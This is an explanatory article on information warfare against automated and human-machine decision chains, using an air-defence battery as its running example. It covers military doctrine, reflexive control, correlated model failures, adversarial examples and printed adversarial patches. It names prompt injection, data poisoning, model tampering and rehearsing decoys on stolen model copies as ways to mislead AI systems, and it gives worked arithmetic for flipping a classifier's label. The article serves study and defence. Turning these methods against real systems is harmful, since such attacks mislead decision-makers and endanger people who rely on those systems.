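# Information warfare against automated and human-machine decision chains

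## What a decision chain is and how information can be used against it

A decision chain is the sequence of steps from observing something to acting on it. A person or a machine carries out each step and passes the result to the next. Banks use decision chains to approve loans, and armed forces use them to decide what to shoot at. Information warfare is the use of information, true or false, to change, disrupt or take over an opponent's decisions, and the defence of one's own decisions against the same. For most of its history, the targets were people, such as generals, their staffs and whole populations. Once machines took over some of the steps, an opponent could also feed a machine false information and let it run exactly as its builders intended.

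### An air-defence chain

In a missile battery that guards a stretch of coast, for example, a radar sends out pulses and turns the echoes into a track, which records an object's position, height, speed and heading and is updated every few seconds. A program called a classifier labels the track as an airliner, a fighter, a cruise missile, a drone or a flock of birds. Data-fusion software combines that label with other sources, such as a second radar, filed flight plans and the reply from the aircraft's transponder, the radio device that transmits its identity. Recommendation software then ranks the tracks by apparent danger and proposes a response to each. An officer accepts or rejects the proposal, and a launcher fires if the officer accepts.

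Every handover from the radar through to the recommendation software is a machine-machine link, where one automated system acts on another's output with no person in between. Nobody checks the label before the fusion software uses it, and nobody could keep up with dozens of tracks refreshing every few seconds. The handover from the recommendation software to the officer is a machine-human link, where a person receives a machine's output and decides what to do with it. The recommendation software is a decision support system, which gathers data and recommends or ranks actions for a person to decide on. If missiles arrive too fast for anyone to approve each shot, the crew may switch the battery to automatic. This removes the officer from the chain, so the link to the launcher also becomes machine-machine.

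People can carry out the same chain. A lookout with binoculars telephones in a report, a colleague identifies the aircraft from a chart of silhouettes, a plotter marks it on a map beside reports from other posts, a staff officer advises, the commander decides and a gun crew fires. The steps come in the same order, and a lie can enter at much the same places, but the links carry different kinds of information. The lookout speaks in words, with a tone of voice and perhaps a "probably", and the plotter can ring back and ask for a second look. The radar sends numbers in a fixed format, and the classifier processes any numbers that fit the format. People are slower, they tire, and a persuasive voice on the telephone can mislead them. But lookouts at different posts tend to make different mistakes, whereas fifty batteries with the same classifier will mislabel the same track in the same way. Engineers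 call this a correlated failure, in which many systems fail at once because they share a model, a data source or a design.

### Classifiers, language models and agents

A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed list of categories. It usually gives each category a score, say 0.90 for fighter, 0.08 for airliner and 0.02 for everything else, and the next program takes the highest. Engineers can write the sorting rules by hand, but now they more often let the program learn them from training data, here a large set of recorded tracks that people have already labelled. Training adjusts the program's internal numbers in small steps until its labels mostly match the people's. The finished set of numbers is the model. It captures whatever regularities the training data contained, including ones unrelated to what makes an aircraft a fighter. Unless its designers add a way to abstain, it also assigns a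 label to every track, even one unlike anything in the training data.

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what text comes next, then trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. At the battery, one might condense a night's reports into a paragraph for the officer. The model receives both the operator's instructions and the reports as text, which matters a good deal for its security. An AI agent is a language model that can take actions, such as running software or sending messages, to pursue a task. At the battery, an agent could also query the flight-plan database, request tracks from a neighbouring battery and put a file on the officer's screen. Each of those actions adds a step to the chain, and an agent that acts on another agent's message adds a machine-machine link.

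### Machines as targets in US doctrine

Military thinkers were slow to agree on whether information warfare was about machines or minds. In *What Is Information Warfare?*, the analyst Martin Libicki (1995) described a wargame that the US defence secretary's office sponsored in the autumn of 1994. The team playing the United States took the term to mean hacking into the enemy's computers. The opposing team took it to mean psychological manipulation through the media, and the two efforts never engaged each other. Libicki doubted that the term named a single thing and sorted its uses into seven loosely related forms, from electronic jamming to propaganda. The US government still has no official definition of information warfare, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024).

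Doctrine, the guidance that armed forces write for their own commanders, is more precise about targets. The main US text was Joint Publication 3-13. Its first edition, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine for Information Operations* (1998), described the purpose of information operations as affecting an opponent's information-based processes, "whether human or automated". Its examples ranged from national leaders' decisions to the automatic control of telephone and power networks. It defined information warfare narrowly, as information operations against a specific adversary in a crisis or conflict.

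Eight years later, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Information Operations* (2006) no longer used the term but gave machines more prominence. It defined its subject as the combined use of electronic warfare, computer network operations, psychological operations, deception and secrecy to "influence, disrupt, corrupt or usurp adversarial human and automated decision making", while protecting one's own. It also cautioned that targeting automated decisions is "only as effective as the human adversary's reliance on such decisions". At the battery, a corrupted recommendation achieves little if the officer habitually ignores the screen, but a great deal if the crew has switched to automatic.

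The 2012 edition dropped the phrase. Its definition, which the Congressional Research Service reproduces, refers only to "the decision making of adversaries and potential adversaries". That wording does not exclude machines, but US officers seem to have read it as being about people. A comparison sheet in the Joint Staff J7's *Joint Operations Module*, a course file for senior officers, describes the decision-making as that of leaders.

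Automated systems then came back in two roles, as friendly systems to support and as targets. By July 2019 the Joint Requirements Oversight Council (2019), a panel of senior US officers, wrote of the need to "support human and automated decision making". This reuses the 2006 wording but applies it to helping friendly forces instead of attacking hostile ones. The same task appears in JP 3-04, *Information in Joint Operations*, which replaced JP 3-13 in September 2022. Automated systems also became targets again, under another name. JP 3-04 directs commanders to affect the behaviour of "relevant actors", which the comparison sheet from Joint Staff J7 lists as individuals, groups, populations and automated systems whose capabilities or behaviour could affect an operation's success. Outsiders depend on such summaries because web access to current joint publications requires a military access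 card, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Pubs* (2025). Chinese military writers plan along comparable lines for counter-AI, meaning measures to mislead, degrade or destroy an opponent's AI systems.

All this shows what planners want to affect, but it isn't evidence that they have a method that works. The 2006 text says little about how to deceive a machine. It defines "deceive" as causing a person to believe what is not true, but a radar classifier can make an error without anyone at that point in the chain believing anything. The text places human decisions in a "cognitive dimension" of perceptions and emotions, and automated ones in an "informational dimension" of data and networks. The closest it comes to describing the deception of a machine is its definition of "exploit", which includes planting false information in an adversary's command systems. It also assumes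 that the same qualities of information, including accuracy, relevance and timeliness, generally matter for both human and automated decisions.

### Semantic attack

In 1995, Libicki distinguished semantic attacks from hacker warfare, which makes systems stop operating. A system under semantic attack keeps running and appears to its users to be working correctly, but it will "generate answers at variance with reality". This appearance of normality is part of the definition, so the attack has failed if users notice it.

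Jamming the battery's radar is therefore not a semantic attack, because the crew sees the noise on the screen, knows that something is wrong, and turns to another radar. A false identity gives no such warning, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose one track in a hundred is hostile, so the odds of hostility start at 1 to 99. Hostile aircraft are labelled "fighter" 20 times as often as harmless ones, and fail to answer a transponder query 10 times as often. For a track with both signs, the fusion software multiplies 1 by 20 and by 10 to get odds of 200 to 99, or a probability of about 67 per cent, and the recommendation software puts the track at the top of its list. If the same aircraft instead transmits the code of a scheduled airliner, the result changes. In past records, a valid code is 50 times as common among harmless aircraft, so the software divides by 50 instead of multiplying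 by 10. The probability falls to 0.4 per cent, and the track drops off the officer's list. The arithmetic was correct both times and no component failed, so a maintenance check would find nothing to repair.

Libicki's own examples were civilian. A nuclear plant that monitors seismic activity might shut down because someone had tricked its sensors into registering an earthquake. A medical server that learns from doctors' case histories might overrate a useless drug if an opponent fed it bad histories. A server that rates banks by the business they attract might rate a sham bank highly because of fake transactions, and so lead people to put real money into it.

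Libicki did not consider semantic attack urgent and placed it in a category called "by far the most fictitious" of the seven, because few systems then learned from their surroundings and acted on sensor data. By the time such systems existed, Libicki expected designers to have safeguards ready: several types of sensor, digital signatures, and enough human oversight to catch data that a computer accepts but a person would recognise as phony. These systems are now common, but the safeguards have limits. A digital signature proves who sent a message, not that its content is true, so a false reading from a fooled sensor will still carry a valid signature. Human oversight helps only if the person sees the underlying data and has time to check it, and Libicki conceded that fraud on a network can happen too fast for a person to catch.

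The information can also be true. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advised deception planners in 2006 that giving real activity a false purpose is usually more efficient than inventing activity. An air force could fly real aircraft along an airliner route, at airliner speed, every day for a month. Every track would be accurate, but a classifier that its operators kept updating with recent tracks and a crew that had watched them could both come to treat the pattern as harmless. Reflexive control, a Soviet and Russian theory of giving opponents grounds for the decision one wants them to make, builds on the same possibility.

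### Five points of attack

An opponent can reach the battery's chain at five points.

- Live inputs are whatever the sensors and receivers pick up at the moment. A decoy can return the echo of a larger aircraft. Signal spoofing means sending a false signal, such as a false satellite position, that a receiver takes for a real one; the borrowed airliner code is a case of it. An adversarial example is an input altered so that a machine misjudges it, often in a way that would not mislead a person. For a language model that reads incoming reports, the counterpart is prompt injection, text placed in the material that the model then treats as an instruction. None of this requires access to the battery's own computers.
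- Stored or training data include the flight plans, the library of known radar signatures and the recorded tracks from which the classifier learned. Planting false or crafted material there is data poisoning. It can happen months before the engagement and far from the coast.
- The model itself is open to theft and to tampering. With a stolen copy, an opponent can try out decoys in private until one works. An opponent who can change the model's internal numbers may be able to leave it accurate on everything except the one kind of aircraft that matters.
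- Computing and communications carry each result to the next step. Cutting a data link is plain disruption, and the crew will notice. Delaying one radar's reports by a few seconds, or altering them on the way, can pass for normal service.
- At the handover to a person, every machine may be right and the officer may still decide wrongly. A flood of genuine but trivial alerts can bury the one that counts. A long record of good advice can do harm too, because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or its silence, against other available evidence.

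In 2006 the Joint Chiefs of Staff gave a shorter list of three ways to affect an opponent's information: add, modify or remove it; act on the infrastructure that carries, stores and processes it; or influence how people receive and interpret it. These cover the inputs, the stored data, the communications and the officer. The list has no clear place for how a machine interprets information, probably because the Joint Chiefs thought of automated decisions as "pre-programmed". A model that has learned from data interprets information by rules that no programmer wrote, and an opponent can study those rules.

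An attack on one step of a decision chain changes the final decision only if the error survives the later steps. Suppose a decoy fools the classifier 90 per cent of the time, the false label survives data fusion in half of those cases, and the officer accepts the resulting recommendation in 60 per cent of the cases that remain. The decoy then produces the wrong decision 27 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.6). Without the officer, the figure is 45 per cent, and if the fusion software also simply passes on the classifier's label, it is 90 per cent. The harm a decoy does therefore depends on how independently the later steps check the earlier ones.

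An attacker seldom knows those figures. Libicki reported that in the 1994 game neither team could work out how the other's information systems were wired, so nobody could prove that most of the proposed operations would succeed. The 2006 doctrine is based on the opposite assumption, that planners with finite resources can understand how an opponent makes decisions. Much of the disagreement about how dangerous these attacks are is about how well an attacker can understand a given target.

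### Attack and ordinary error

These chains can also fail without an attack. A flock of birds returns an odd radar echo, a technician enters the wrong flight plan, or the training data contain too few aircraft of some type. In each case, the officer's screen may look the same as it would during an attack. Libicki counted a logistics or weather system as part of information warfare only if an opponent targets it. For messages to people, the Congressional Research Service similarly distinguishes misinformation, which is false by mistake, from disinformation, which is false on purpose.

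The difference matters in practice because error and attack follow different statistics. Engineers can measure how often a classifier confuses fighters with airliners on ordinary days and set their thresholds accordingly. The factor of 50 for a valid transponder code was such a measurement, and it held only while hostile aircraft did not copy codes. Once one does, the factor is wrong, but the software keeps dividing by it. Nobody chooses when an accidental error occurs or which aircraft it involves, but an opponent can choose both and repeat whatever worked.

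It is hard to tell an attack from an accident after the event, especially if the attack is semantic, because a successful semantic attack leaves few signs of trouble. The absence of recorded attacks is therefore weak evidence that none took place. It is just as easy to mistake an accident for an attack, because a crew that has fired on the wrong aircraft has a strong incentive to blame enemy deception. To establish an attack, an investigator has to show that an opponent altered something in the chain or in what it observed, and that the alteration changed the decision. If a battery fires on an airliner because of a faulty label, the accident shows that the chain can reach that decision, but not whether an opponent could have caused it deliberately.

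## Theories of why machines and people are deceived differently

An attacker who wants to change a decision needs some idea of how the target will reach it. Soviet researchers began to build a theory around this need in the early 1960s and called it reflexive control. One of them, Vladimir Lefebvre, defined it as a process in which one enemy "transmits the reasons or bases for making decisions" to another, according to US analyst Timothy Thomas's *Russia's Reflexive Control Theory and the Military* (2004). The opponent believes he is deciding freely but makes the decision the other side wanted. Reflexive control would include giving a missile crew a good reason to fire at the wrong aircraft, but not breaking into the battery's computers and launching a missile.

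### The filter and the degrees of reflex

Russian authors use the word "filter" for the concepts, knowledge and experience a commander uses to separate useful information from useless and true from false. Colonel S. Leonenko, who wrote about reflexive control in a Russian army journal in 1995, thought the deceiver's main task was to find the weak link in this filter. A general's filter includes his favourite tactics and his psychology. Thomas added that the filter now includes computers. In the air-defence example, it would consist of the classifier's learned rules, the weights in the fusion software and the officer's habits.

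Leonenko also graded how deeply each side thinks about the other. An air force that sends its bombers by the shortest route, whatever the battery does, has a degree of reflex of zero. If it finds the gap in the radar's coverage and flies through it, assuming the crew has not considered its plans, its degree is one. If it expects the crew to have anticipated those plans and covered the gap with a second radar, and so sends decoys into the gap while the bombers go elsewhere, its degree is two. According to the theory, the side with the higher degree has the better chance of winning.

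On this scale, an ordinary classifier stays at the degree its designers set until someone retrains it, while a crew can move up a degree overnight after one bad experience. But machines can reason deeply about an opponent when the rules are fixed. Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019) noted in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* that AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing itself, played 29 million games in about 40 days. Such reasoning is harder in war because the opponent can change the rules.

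Some ways of steering an opponent work only on people. Major General M. D. Ionov, another Russian theorist, listed four methods: threats and shows of force, false information about the situation, interference with the opponent's way of deciding, and changes to the time available to decide. Thomas's survey also mentions blackmail and compromising officers. Nobody can blackmail or frighten a classifier, but this real advantage of machines is limited because an opponent can still bribe or threaten the people who write the software, label the training data and install the updates. Ionov's other three methods apply directly to machines. A decoy is false information, planted training data interfere with how a model decides, and a surprise attack shortens the time available at every link in the decision chain.

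One of Thomas's examples centers on fear. In October 1993, members of the Russian parliament were occupying their building in Moscow, and President Boris Yeltsin could not get them out. The security services let demonstrators overrun a police communications post, then broadcast on an unused frequency what sounded like two senior officers planning to storm the building. The officers' orders were to get "the Chechen", meaning the speaker of parliament, Ruslan Khasbulatov, and kill him if necessary. Within minutes, Khasbulatov and his ally Alexander Rutskoi appeared on the balcony and told the crowd to seize the television station instead, which gave Yeltsin grounds to act against them. A program monitoring the same frequency could have transcribed the threat, but it could not have feared for its life. Thomas heard the story from a lieutenant in the interior ministry, and the story's only evidence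 that the broadcast influenced the two men is the timing.

Later Russian writers have disagreed about whether the machine or the person is the better target. In *Russia's Reflexive Control Theory* (2019), Thomas quoted V. N. Karankevich, who argued in 2006 that deceiving enemy reconnaissance matters less than controlling the decision-maker. In 2017, F. Chausov instead targeted the whole cycle of finding, assessing, deciding and striking, and included virus attacks on networks among the techniques. According to *Applying Principles of Reflexive Control in Information and Cyber Operations*, both views fit within Russian theory because it treats information as both technical data and cognitive content.

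This breadth makes the theory hard to test. Thomas's 2019 survey lists about twenty uses, from arms negotiations to e-mails that tricked Russian activists into downloading a virus. Some Russians regard the US Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile-defence programme of the 1980s, as reflexive control that lured the Soviet Union into ruinous spending. An opponent's mistake is easy to label as reflexive control once it has happened, and neither of Thomas's surveys counts the attempts that failed.

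### Leonenko on computers

Leonenko concluded that computers can make reflexive control harder, because a fast and accurate machine can process the data, calculate the options and expose the deception. In other cases they make it easier, because a computer lacks a person's intuitive reasoning. Leonenko also saw that deceivers would now have to influence reconnaissance equipment and weapons guidance systems, which are "impassive in assessing what is occurring" and so neither panic nor become suspicious.

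Both conclusions can be right, depending on whether the machine's data contain evidence of the deception. Suppose a false airliner jumps 20 kilometres between two radar updates five seconds apart. Software can flag the impossible speed at once on every track, whereas a tired officer might miss it. If the attacker instead copies the speed, route and transponder code of a scheduled flight, the data are consistent. An officer who had heard on the radio that the airline's pilots were on strike would be suspicious, but software could detect the contradiction only if someone had connected it to that news. Much of what Leonenko called intuition may therefore be wider knowledge, and designers can give software some of that knowledge.

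Thomas distinguished between deceiving the sensors that collect information and deceiving the people who interpret it, and pointed out that an error in one can pass to the other. Yugoslav forces fooled NATO's sensors over Kosovo, and NATO fired at fake targets. People further along the chain could use their intuition, but they had only the sensor data to work from.

### Narrow input and corroboration

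The security technologist Bruce Schneier took up Libicki's idea of the semantic attack in his essay *The Third Wave of Network Attacks* (2000) and explained more exactly what computers lack. Programs accept input in a rigid form, and usually much less of it than a person making the same decision would have. A person who hears something surprising looks for corroboration almost by instinct. A program cannot demand corroboration and often cannot work out what would count as it. Schneier's example was a forged press release that had just made a company's shares fall sharply, with the largest losses going to people who had preprogrammed orders to sell.

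The example also shows a human failure, because the staff of the news service that first published the forgery had checked neither its origin nor its contents. Schneier also made this point and ended by remarking that amateurs attack machines and professionals target people. The essay shows that corroboration is valuable, but it doesn't show that people will reliably ask for it.

The point about narrow input has since weakened, because AI agents can read free text, notice gaps and search for more evidence during a task. Schneier and Barath Raghavan revised the argument accordingly in *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (2025). OODA stands for observe, orient, decide and act, the loop that US Air Force colonel John Boyd used to describe a fighter pilot's decisions. An agent on the open internet gets many of its observations from sources that an adversary may control, so the adversary can also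 supply the corroboration it looks for. A web page can claim anything, whereas a stealth aircraft is constrained by the physics of radar. Schneier and Raghavan concluded that an agent can be any two of fast, smart and secure. A fast and smart agent has no time to verify its inputs, a smart and secure one is slow because it checks everything, and a fast and secure one has to be limited in what it can do. A person in a hurry faces much the same choice. Schneier and Raghavan argued for this trade-off from the way language models work and did not measure it.

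The strongest argument that machines can resist deception better than people is that they can compare far more sources and can also test a single source methodically. *The history of the semantic hacking project and the lessons it teaches* (Thompson and Guillory, 2025) recounts how the Semantic Hacking Project, which ran at Dartmouth College from 2001 to 2003, proposed three defences for cases with only one source and four for cases with several. One models how a stream of information should develop and flags departures, such as weather sensor readings that stray from the forecast. Another compares writing styles to find out whether one author wrote many supposedly separate messages. A third borrows from the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's version of twenty questions, in which some of the answers may be lies. If a source can lie at most once, a program can seek corroboration by asking the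 same question three times and trusting the majority answer, but a real opponent may not keep to such a limit. The project built a working prototype of only one of the seven defences.

Cross-checking works only if the sources are independent, and an attacker can fake independence. In 1999, three people bought shares in a defunct company, NEI Webworld, for 17 cents or less, then posted more than 500 messages under many names about an imminent takeover. The price reached $15 within a day. Anyone who checked the messages against each other would have found that many of them agreed. Thompson and Guillory think linguistic analysis could have traced the messages to three authors. This is plausible, but nobody was running such analysis on those message boards.

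Military sensors are harder to fake than message-board accounts, but the same problem arises. Geist and Blumenthal (2019), in *Military Deception*, argued that any method of combining sources depends on its built-in assumptions, and that wrong assumptions give wrong conclusions even with excellent software. They also argued that the hiding side has an advantage because it knows the truth about its own forces and can model them completely, while the searching side has to build its tracking software from noisy and possibly false data. They imagined "fog of war machines", automated planners that would use this advantage to generate confusing signatures.

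By 2026 Gary Corn, a former US Cyber Command lawyer, was describing in *Symposium on Cyber, International Law and Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* the rapid development of generative AI to create false radar, acoustic and thermal signatures. Corn also accepted that AI can make sense of sensor data in quantities that overwhelm people. Adding sensors makes deception more expensive, because a decoy that has to fool radar, infrared and radio receivers together costs more than one that fools radar alone. The size of the increase depends on the equipment.

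### Rehearsal on a copy

A model is a file, and two copies of it give the same output for the same input if the software has no random element. A decoy that fools a stolen copy will therefore fool the original if the sensors deliver the same input. Suppose each new decoy design has an independent 1 per cent chance of fooling the classifier. If the attacker tries 500 designs on the copy, the chance that at least one works is 99.3 per cent (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰). Against a live crew, the attacker's first attempt would have a 1 per cent chance of success, and each failure would make the crew more alert.

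Feldman and colleagues pointed out that the leading academic and commercial models are few and often public, so an opponent can download a copy instead of stealing one. Developers who adapt such a model for military use usually retrain only a small part of it, so the rest is likely to keep its weaknesses. Models built in secret from real and simulated data may be safer, but they cost more.

The defender can rehearse attacks too, since it has the actual model and can attack it millions of times before deployment. Feldman and colleagues recommended developing several different models for the same task and rebuilding them regularly, so that a captured copy soon goes out of date. Attackers can also study people, for example by using psychological profiles of individual officers, which Thomas mentions. But a profile predicts an officer's reactions much less accurately than a copy predicts a model's,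 and no stand-in will react exactly as the officer would. A trick that works on the copied model can still fail in the field, where weather, viewing angle and the other sensors differ from the attacker's test conditions.

### Speed, tight coupling and Boyd's loop

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them, and called these normal accidents. Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, applied the argument to military AI. Normal accidents happen in systems that are both complex, meaning that the parts interact in ways nobody can fully foresee, and tightly coupled, meaning that each step follows the last too quickly to leave time for recovery. Complexity calls for people on the spot who can use their own judgement, while tight coupling calls for a fast response from the centre, and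 it is hard to organise for both. A battery on automatic is tightly coupled because a wrong label can reach the launcher before anyone has read it. The link between a lookout and a plotter who talk by telephone is looser, since the plotter can take a minute to ring back.

Perrow's theory is about accidents, in which a harmful combination of events comes up by chance. An attacker can look for such a combination and bring it about. Feldman and colleagues expected the search for such weaknesses in AI weapons to become a permanent feature of military strategy. But although complexity makes failures likely, it also makes a particular failure hard to arrange, because an attacker can't foresee all the interactions in a complex system any better than its owner can.

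Slow decisions can also be dangerous. A crew that takes two minutes to identify a missile ninety seconds away is too late, however sound its judgement. Faster work at one link can also leave more time at another. If software sorts the tracks in one second instead of sixty, the officer has 59 more seconds to question the result. Feldman and colleagues doubted that commanders would use the time that way. They expected competition to push people out of the chain until the last one left was a "killswitch operator" watching a system that never switches off.

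Johnson's main objection concerned orientation, the step in Boyd's loop in which a commander's culture, experience and grasp of the situation give meaning to what he observes. Boyd considered this the most important step, though popular accounts treat the loop as a race that the faster side wins. Johnson argued that machine learning has no equivalent. It finds patterns in past data, so its predictions get worse where data are sparse, poor or manipulated, whereas people can reason to the best explanation of something they have never seen before. This matters for deception because an opponent who knows which situations the training data covered can create one that they did not. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) makes the related argument that commercial AI succeeds in favourable institutional conditions that war may not provide.

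Orientation can also be a weakness. Like Leonenko's filter, it consists largely of experience, habits and expectations, which reflexive control exploits. Geist and Blumenthal recall that British planners in the Second World War persuaded the Germans to expect the invasion of France at Pas-de-Calais instead of Normandy. The German commanders had plenty of experience, and they used it to interpret the evidence the deception gave them. Johnson conceded that human rules of thumb produce biases and blind spots, and that algorithms could arguably reduce errors due to bias, fatigue and stress.

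Johnson reasoned from Boyd, Clausewitz and chaos theory, and did not compare people and machines facing the same deception. Part of the critique is also out of date, because it was aimed largely at algorithms trained once on a fixed set of data, while current agents can look for new information as they work. The claim that an opponent will seek out unfamiliar situations still holds, but how badly a given system copes with them has to be tested.

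### Three people and three copies

A majority vote can protect three people from deception better than it protects three copies of one model. Suppose that a false signal misleads each person 20 per cent of the time and that they judge independently. The majority is wrong if exactly two are misled (3 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 9.6 per cent) or all three are (0.2³ = 0.8 per cent), which makes 10.4 per cent. Three copies of one model that receive the same input always give the same answer, so if the signal misleads one copy 20 per cent of the time, it misleads the majority just as often.

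Correlated failure matters more across a whole force. If fifty batteries each have a 20 per cent chance of being fooled, the average number fooled is ten, whether the crews judge independently or all rely on one model. But the chance that all fifty are fooled together is effectively zero if the crews judge independently, and 20 per cent if they use copies of one model with the same input. Commanders who each choose the best model available may therefore leave the force worse off. As *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) recounts, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved a result of this type in 2021: a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker yet do more harm overall than noisier, independent judgements.

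Buying models from different companies protects against shared errors less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent if they had picked at random among the wrong answers. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. The study measured ordinary errors on exam questions and did not test whether an input designed to mislead one model would mislead the others.

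Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found a similar pattern in forecasts. Three models of the GPT-4o generation, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, estimated the probabilities of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect positive one. Spiro compared this with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, taken from earlier work. The real gap is probably smaller, because Spiro measured error as the forecast minus the outcome. The same outcome enters every model's error, so even forecasters who reason independently will show some correlation.

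*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) raises the more general difficulty that models may agree because some questions are hard for everyone. If two models are each right 80 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong on 68 per cent of questions (0.8² + 0.2²). But if half the questions are easy and both models always get them right, while on the hard half each is right 60 per cent of the time, independently of the other, the figure rises to 76 per cent, even though the models have nothing in common but the questions. How much of the agreement counts as excessive therefore depends on the choice of baseline.

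The 10.4 per cent for people is also a best case. Three officers who trained at the same school and look at the same falsified screen are not independent, and they become even less independent if they all consult the same language model. Spiro looked for this influence in 179 forecasting questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch, and found none beyond the general movement towards the truth. But the study had only about a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and the forecasters were unusually skilled.

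The machine's error rate may also differ from 20 per cent. If the signal misleads a model less than 10.4 per cent of the time, one copy does better than the three people. Designers can also reduce the correlation between copies by giving each one a different sensor or by using different models. According to research summarised in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, many tasks have many equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases, so diversity need not reduce accuracy.

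### A person who reviews the machine

Suppose that an attack misleads the machine 20 per cent of the time and an officer reviews each recommendation. If the officer accepts 90 per cent of the wrong ones, 18 per cent of all decisions are still wrong (0.2 × 0.9), so the review is almost useless. If the officer accepts only 30 per cent of them, the figure falls to 6 per cent, so the review prevents most of the errors.

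This assumes that the officer never rejects a correct recommendation and always decides correctly after rejecting a wrong one. A very suspicious officer might accept only 30 per cent of the errors but also reject 20 per cent of the good advice. If every such rejection leads to a wrong decision, that adds 16 percentage points (0.8 × 0.2) to the error rate, and the total of 22 per cent is worse than having no reviewer. The officer needs to be able to tell good advice from bad, and general distrust of the machine is no substitute for that ability.

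An officer's rate of accepting machine errors also varies with working conditions. Johnson cites studies in which people deferred to machines more as the work became more demanding, hurried and stressful, so the same officer might accept 30 per cent of errors on a quiet morning and 90 per cent during a raid. An attacker can time the deception for a raid and choose the kind of error. A decoy that fools the radar but looks absurd on camera will probably fail if the officer can see the camera picture, while a false position that appears on every screen gives the officer no conflicting evidence. Measuring actual acceptance rates requires experiments.

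### Decoys and attention

The Russian colonel S. A. Komov, who wrote about information warfare in the 1990s, included "overload" among its methods and described it as sending the enemy a very large number of messages. Suppose a reviewer receives 60 alerts an hour and has time to check 20. If an attacker adds 60 decoys, the reviewer can check only 20 of 120, so a genuine alert's chance of being checked falls from one in three to one in six without the attacker having to hide or alter it.

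The calculation assumes that decoys look like real alerts, take as long to check and come up for checking at random. If software could remove half the decoys without losing any real alerts, 90 would remain and the reviewer would check 22 per cent. The case for machines is strongest here, because a program with enough computing power could examine all 120 without tiring. The attacker's obvious response is to study the program. Feldman and colleagues warned that an opponent who learns a classifier's weak regions can flood it with false alarms while making the dangerous input harder to detect. The attacker would then influence which alerts the reviewer sees.

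None of the theories provides the 20 per cent figure that two of these calculations start from. They explain why a person might ask for corroboration, why a copied model is easier to practise on and why a tired officer might miss what software would catch, but not how often each of these happens. The rates could also differ between attacks, since a forged voice on the telephone and a painted decoy exploit different weaknesses. A fair comparison between a person and a machine requires giving both the same false information, the same time and the same access to other sources, then counting the errors.

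## Laboratory attacks on sensors, image classifiers and game-playing programs

Researchers can roughly compare how altered images mislead programs and people by showing both the same picture and counting the mistakes of each. The research began with tests on machines alone, in which a team found that a change too small for a person to notice could make an image classifier give a confident wrong answer.

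### How a small change flips the answer

A simple classifier with invented numbers shows how slightly changing the brightness of each pixel can change an image's label. The classifier takes an image of 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 255, multiplies each brightness by a weight and adds up the results. It labels the image "fighter" if the total is above zero and "airliner" if it is below. Every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and one picture of a fighter scores +60. An attacker who knows the weights darkens each pixel with a positive weight by one unit and brightens each pixel with a negative weight by one unit. Each change lowers the score by 0.01, so all 10,000 lower it by 100, to −40, and the label becomes "airliner".

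Random noise of the same size would almost never do this. If every pixel moves up or down by one unit at random, most of the changes cancel out and the score typically shifts by about 1 (0.01 × √10,000). The attacker's change shifts the score 100 times as far because every pixel moves it in the same direction. The gap widens with the size of the image, since the attacker's effect grows with the number of pixels and the effect of noise grows only with the square root of that number. Engineers who test a classifier with random noise can therefore miss the weakness.

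Real image classifiers are neural networks, which stack many such sums in layers with other operations in between. But over a small range of brightness, their scores still change roughly in proportion to the input, and small changes across many pixels can add up, as *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) explains. Anyone with a copy of the network can calculate whether to brighten or darken each pixel.

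### From altered pixels to printed patches

Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported the effect in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). Their altered images also fooled networks with a different design or different training data, so an attacker could prepare an image on one model and use it against another. They could not fully explain why a network that classified new images well failed on altered copies that looked identical. They suggested that images that fool a network are extremely rare but lie close to almost every ordinary image, as rational numbers lie close to every point on a line.

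*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that the main cause was the adding-up effect in the example above. This explanation also accounted for the transfer between models and gave a fast way to produce altered images. The team added such images to the training data with their correct labels, a defence now called adversarial training. The cause is still in dispute. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) summarises another explanation, that networks rely on features that predict the right label but have no causal connection to it.

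These early attacks changed the image file. At the missile battery, that would mean breaking into the computers between the camera and the classifier. An attacker with a printed pattern needs no such access because the pattern changes the scene in front of the camera. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) reviews the field's move toward printed attacks. In 2016 Mahmood Sharif and colleagues attacked face recognition with printed spectacle frames. In 2017 Tom Brown and colleagues introduced the adversarial patch, a small printed area that can determine a classifier's answer whatever else is in the picture. Other teams put printed patterns on road signs and clothing. A patch doesn't have to be invisible, because a person who notices an odd sticker on a car still recognizes the car.

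### Patches seen from above

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, tested patches on ordinary cars. With full access to its parameters, they attacked YOLOv3, an older program that finds objects in an image and gives each one a confidence score. One patch, about 1.2 by 0.8 metres, lay on the car's roof. Another design surrounded the car with three strips, each 3.2 metres long. When the researchers pasted the patterns into images digitally, the strips cut the detector's confidence by 86 per cent and the roof patch cut it by 73 per cent.

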